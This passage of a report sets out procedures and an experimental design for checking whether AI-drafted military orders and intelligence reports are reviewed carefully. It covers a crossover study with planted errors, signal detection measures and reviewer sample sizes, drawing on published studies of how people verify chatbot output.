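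| 7. Ordinary software copies the validated text into the official template for the commander to sign. | Reasoned |

Step 6 should override step 5 whenever they conflict. An inverted phase line may match an extract from a faulty transcript and so appear in black, while a harmless blank about a review meeting appears in red.

If the order has to go out in an hour, the staff should still apply steps 1, 3 and 6 to the most dangerous lines. It can then issue the order with any unvalidated lines marked. A company commander who knows that a travel time is unconfirmed can measure the route.

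### A recommended sequence for an intelligence report

An intelligence report needs a different start, because its most important words express a judgment that belongs to the analyst.

| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The analyst writes the main judgment, its likelihood and the confidence level before using a model. | Reasoned |
| 2. The tool drafts the report as a working sheet, with the analyst's estimative terms locked so that it can't reword them. | Reasoned |
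| 3. Each factual claim has the source passage beside it, including the original description of the source's reliability, and claims without a retrievable source appear in red. | Display and colour tested separately, with accurate marks; the combination reasoned |
| 4. A second analyst opens the sources for the main judgment and counts how many are independent of each other. | Reasoned |
| 5. Every copy and extract states what the model did and who validated the content. | Labels tested, with mixed results; keeping them on extracts reasoned |
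| 6. The report gets its standard format and serial number only after a named person approves its release. | Reasoned |

Urgent warnings are the hardest case because a ship may reach port before a second analyst has opened the sources. The first analyst can still send the warning immediately in a plain message that gives its origin and lists what nobody has checked. The recipient can then prepare to act while someone with the right clearance opens the manifest.

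## Testing whether format reduces checking

A headquarters can test whether its template reduces checking by giving the same claims to two comparable groups of reviewers, one as plain notes and the other as a finished order, and comparing what they look up and flag. If reviewers miss more errors in the finished order, they may be less able to tell which claims are wrong, or less willing to question anything. These problems need different remedies, so a count of missed errors isn't enough to show what to fix.

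### The same claims in two formats

No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with military documents, so a unit has to write its own material. It could start with two invented orders, A and B, of similar length and difficulty. Each contains 40 claims, ten of them false, and a map, table or higher order disproves each false claim. A staff member lays out each order twice, once as plain notes and once in the official template, keeping the wording of every claim the same. The unit then randomly assigns reviewers to four groups.

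| Group | First review | Second review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Order A, plain | Order B, template |
| 2 | Order A, template | Order B, plain |
| 3 | Order B, plain | Order A, template |
| 4 | Order B, template | Order A, plain |

Every reviewer works in both formats but never sees the same content twice. Each order appears equally often in each format and in each position, so an easy order or fatigue during the second review can't produce a false difference between the formats.

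Research on *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation, shows why this rotation matters. In a study of 1,002 people in India, players were better at telling true headlines from false ones after the game than before it. But everyone had seen one set of headlines before the game and the other set after it. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants but swapped the sets for about half of them, and the improvement disappeared. The second set of headlines may simply have been easier, but this isn't proof, because the two studies recruited people differently.

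*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors from a list of categories in AI-generated plans and gave every group the same plans. A unit could choose its false claims the same way, using the four kinds of error from Fort Polk. It could also make each claim true in half the copies and false in the other half, so that the errors don't all fall on lines that look odd anyway.

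### What to record

The main question is what reviewers do, and each way of measuring it has a weakness.

| Measure | How to record it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources opened | Software logs each document and page | A reviewer may open a page without reading it |
| Calculations redone | Reviewers use a worksheet that saves their entries | An experienced officer may do the sum mentally |
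| Claims flagged | Reviewers mark any claim that they would not let go out as it stands | A flag may be a guess |
| Time spent | Software times each page | A slow reviewer may be distracted, not careful |
| Errors left in the approved draft | Someone compares the draft with the answer key | A reviewer may remove an error without knowing it was one |

Small differences in how a study defines checking can change its result a lot. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over about 22 percent of its references but clicked only about 12 percent. Counting both as checking would give nearly twice as much checking as counting only clicks.

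The last measure matters most for the people who receive the order. Biro and colleagues used it in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians, who each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four drafts contained errors and that the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before "sending". According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. The study did not compare formats, but it shows that a small test with working professionals is practical.

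Belief ratings are also worth collecting, but only after the review. A rating box beside every claim could make reviewers more critical and hide the effect of the template, much as early judgments removed the repetition effect in Bell and colleagues' experiments.

### What leads people to verify a chatbot's answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) provide a good model for measuring checking. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and showed a chatbot's answer beside each one. Three of the answers were wrong, and which three varied from person to person. The chatbot was neutral for some participants and warm for others, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!"

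Yazan and colleagues let participants ask the chatbot more questions, click a web search button or use any other source. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the address of every page they opened during the task, whereas earlier studies had often asked people whether they had looked anything up.

Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. They were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they weren't good at judging which questions were hard. Only about 1 percent of the non-AI pages they opened were links the chatbot had supplied.

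The warm tone had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with wrong answers. A researcher who only logged pages would have concluded that tone was harmless, and one who only counted agreement might have assumed that it stopped people from checking. The effect on agreement is tentative because it came from one of many statistical tests, and participants with the warm chatbot did not get significantly fewer of these questions right.

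Opening more non-AI pages did not predict more right answers either. That may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which websites disagree. A route on a map normally has one length, so checking should help an officer more.

The tracking may have affected who took part and how they behaved. Yazan and colleagues report that most people quit the survey when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed knew that it was recording them. Participants also rated their trust in chatbots after the task, so the task may have influenced their ratings. A headquarters can avoid some other weaknesses by running the test on its own computers with a fixed folder of sources, so that it knows exactly what each reviewer could have found.

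The best reason to have each reviewer work in both formats is that personal habit strongly affects how much people check. If the template group happened to include more people who never check, the template would seem to suppress checking even if it had no effect.

### Separating the ability to spot errors from the readiness to flag them

Signal detection theory separates the two reasons for missing errors. In this theory, each claim raises some amount of doubt in the reviewer. False claims raise more doubt on average, but some true claims raise more than some false ones, so the reviewer needs a threshold for how much doubt justifies a flag.

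Let *H* be the share of false claims that reviewers flag and *F* the share of true claims that they flag. The two measures are

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion to a standard normal score. The score marks the point on a bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV.

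Sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between reviewers' average doubt about false claims and their average doubt about true ones. It is 0 if reviewers can't tell the two kinds of claim apart. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A higher *c* means reviewers need more doubt before they flag a claim.

Here is an invented result.

| | Plain notes | Official template |
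| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of false claims flagged, *H* | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Share of true claims flagged, *F* | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.842 | −1.405 |
| Sensitivity, *d'* | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Reviewers distinguish errors equally well in both formats, but they flag claims less readily in the template. Simpler scores would hide this. In an order with 100 claims, ten of them false, reviewers would judge 79 claims correctly in the plain notes and 88 in the template, where they raise far fewer false alarms. The template would score higher on accuracy even though reviewers would miss five errors in it, compared with three in the plain notes. The difference between *H* and *F* is also misleading, because it falls from 50 points to 42, which wrongly suggests that reviewers are worse at telling true claims from false ones in the template.

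Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in an experiment where 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. Compared with people working alone, those who saw the system's recommendation needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present (their thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 lower), but their sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those working alone.

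Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the threshold, and they conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That goes a little too far, because people with more knowledge could have similar thresholds on average without a recommendation moving their thresholds by the same amount. All the participants were also laypeople judging word puzzles.

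Both measures depend on assumptions. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that *d'* is independent of the threshold only if doubt follows bell curves with the same spread for both kinds of claim. Researchers can test this if reviewers rate their doubt on a scale with several levels, but not if reviewers only flag claims. Also, if a reviewer flags none or all of the claims of one kind, *z* is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of claims. A reviewer who flags none of 30 true claims then has an *F* of 0.5/31, or about 0.016.

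The software should also record whether each flag came before or after the reviewer opened a source. Earlier flags show how well the reviewer can pick out doubtful claims by reading alone. Later flags also reflect what the reviewer found, so *d'* for the finished review may fall if the template makes people open the map less often.

### Why a higher threshold needs a different remedy

In the invented example, the reviewers already have the information they need, so the unit should get them to act on smaller doubts. If they lowered their threshold for the template to 0.16 and kept the same sensitivity, they would flag 71 percent of the false claims and 19 percent of the true ones, almost the same as with plain notes. A commander could ask for a minimum number of queries on each draft, or tell officers that nobody will criticise them for questioning a correct line. The unit could also withhold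 the template until officers have checked the content.

If the template lowers *H* to 0.50 but leaves *F* at 0.20, sensitivity falls to 0.84. Reviewers could catch 70 percent of the errors again by flagging more readily, but they would also flag about 38 percent of the true claims. In the order with 100 claims, that means 34 false alarms instead of 18. At five minutes a check, the 16 extra alarms would take 80 minutes. It would be better to put the source extracts beside the claims, or to give each section to someone who knows the subject.

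According to Stanislaw and Todorov, quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty changes, not because they get worse at seeing faults. Remedies that adjust the threshold would fail if inspectors were getting worse at seeing faults. When radiologists discovered that they disagreed about the same X-rays partly because their thresholds differed, they were told to check all the images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. An officer could do the same by marking every line that raises any doubt, then using the map to clear most of them.

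The same measures help evaluate training. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that playing the game made people more sceptical of posts in general but did little or nothing to improve their ability to tell true posts from false ones. A unit that trained its reviewers and counted only the errors they caught could mistake more flagging for better judgment.

### How the test can go wrong

Reviewers who know that a draft is a test will probably check it more carefully than usual, perhaps so carefully that the template makes no difference. The unit could instead announce that some exercise drafts over the next three months will contain planted errors, without identifying them. It should never plant errors in an order for a real operation, and someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct every copy afterwards.

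A test without a time limit has a similar problem. A reviewer with all day can check all 40 claims, so scores will be nearly perfect in both formats. A one-hour limit would force the reviewer to choose which claims to check, as a real deadline does.

Planted errors can also be too easy or of the wrong kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran them through AI review tools. The seven errors that no tool caught were all omissions. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers, and a headquarters wouldn't know either, because its records contain only errors that somebody noticed. People struggle with omissions too, and *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests this is because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The unit should therefore delete some required items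 as well, and score these omissions separately, because a missing line can't be flagged like a false one. A box under each heading for "something is missing here" would let readers report them.

The plain version must contain everything in the official one. If the plain notes leave out an annex that gives the planned speed, reviewers may miss a timing error because they lack that figure, and the official template will look safer than it is. Research on news has the same problem. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, found that people were more sceptical of headlines in a social media layout than of headlines in plain text. But the layout also included a picture and an introductory sentence, which may explain part of the difference.

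The template combines several features, so comparing versions with identical content would not show which feature affects checking. If the template does reduce checking, a third version with the five headings but no serial number or signature block would show whether the signs of approval are responsible. The unit could use the same method to compare other ways of presenting a draft.

### How many reviewers the test needs

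For a test in which everyone reviews both formats, a rough formula for the number of reviewers is

*n* = 7.85 × (*s* / *D*)²

*D* is the smallest average difference worth detecting, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference across reviewers. With 7.85, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size *D* and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

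Suppose the unit wants to detect a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of false claims that reviewers flag. With only ten false claims in each draft, chance alone gives the difference between a reviewer's flagging rates in the two formats a standard deviation of about 21 points. Reviewers will also react differently to the template, so 30 points is a reasonable guess for *s*. With that value, the formula gives 71 reviewers. For a drop of 20 points, as in the invented example, it gives 18, but 20 would be safer because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are small.

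Seabrooke and colleagues planned for a somewhat smaller effect, with *D* equal to 0.3 times *s*. They needed 147 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

If each person reviewed only one format, the study would need far more participants. Detecting a 10-point drop in checking would take roughly 600 people if reviewers' checking rates varied as much as those of Yazan and colleagues' participants.

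Most staffs don't have 71 reviewers. A staff with 12 reviewers could reliably detect only a drop of more than 25 points, so several brigades might have to pool their results. Having each person review two drafts in each format would reduce the 71 to about 53 if the reviewers' reactions to the template are consistent. The reduction is less than half because extra drafts reduce the effect of chance but not the differences between people.

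A small test is especially weak at showing that sensitivity has stayed the same. With these drafts, chance affects *d'* twice as much as it affects *c*. A test with twenty reviewers could show no difference in *d'* even if it had fallen by 0.3. At the same rate of false alarms, that fall would reduce the errors caught from 70 percent to 59 percent. The unit should therefore report the range of values that fit its results. It should also run a pilot with a few reviewers first, to replace the guess of 30 points with a measurement.
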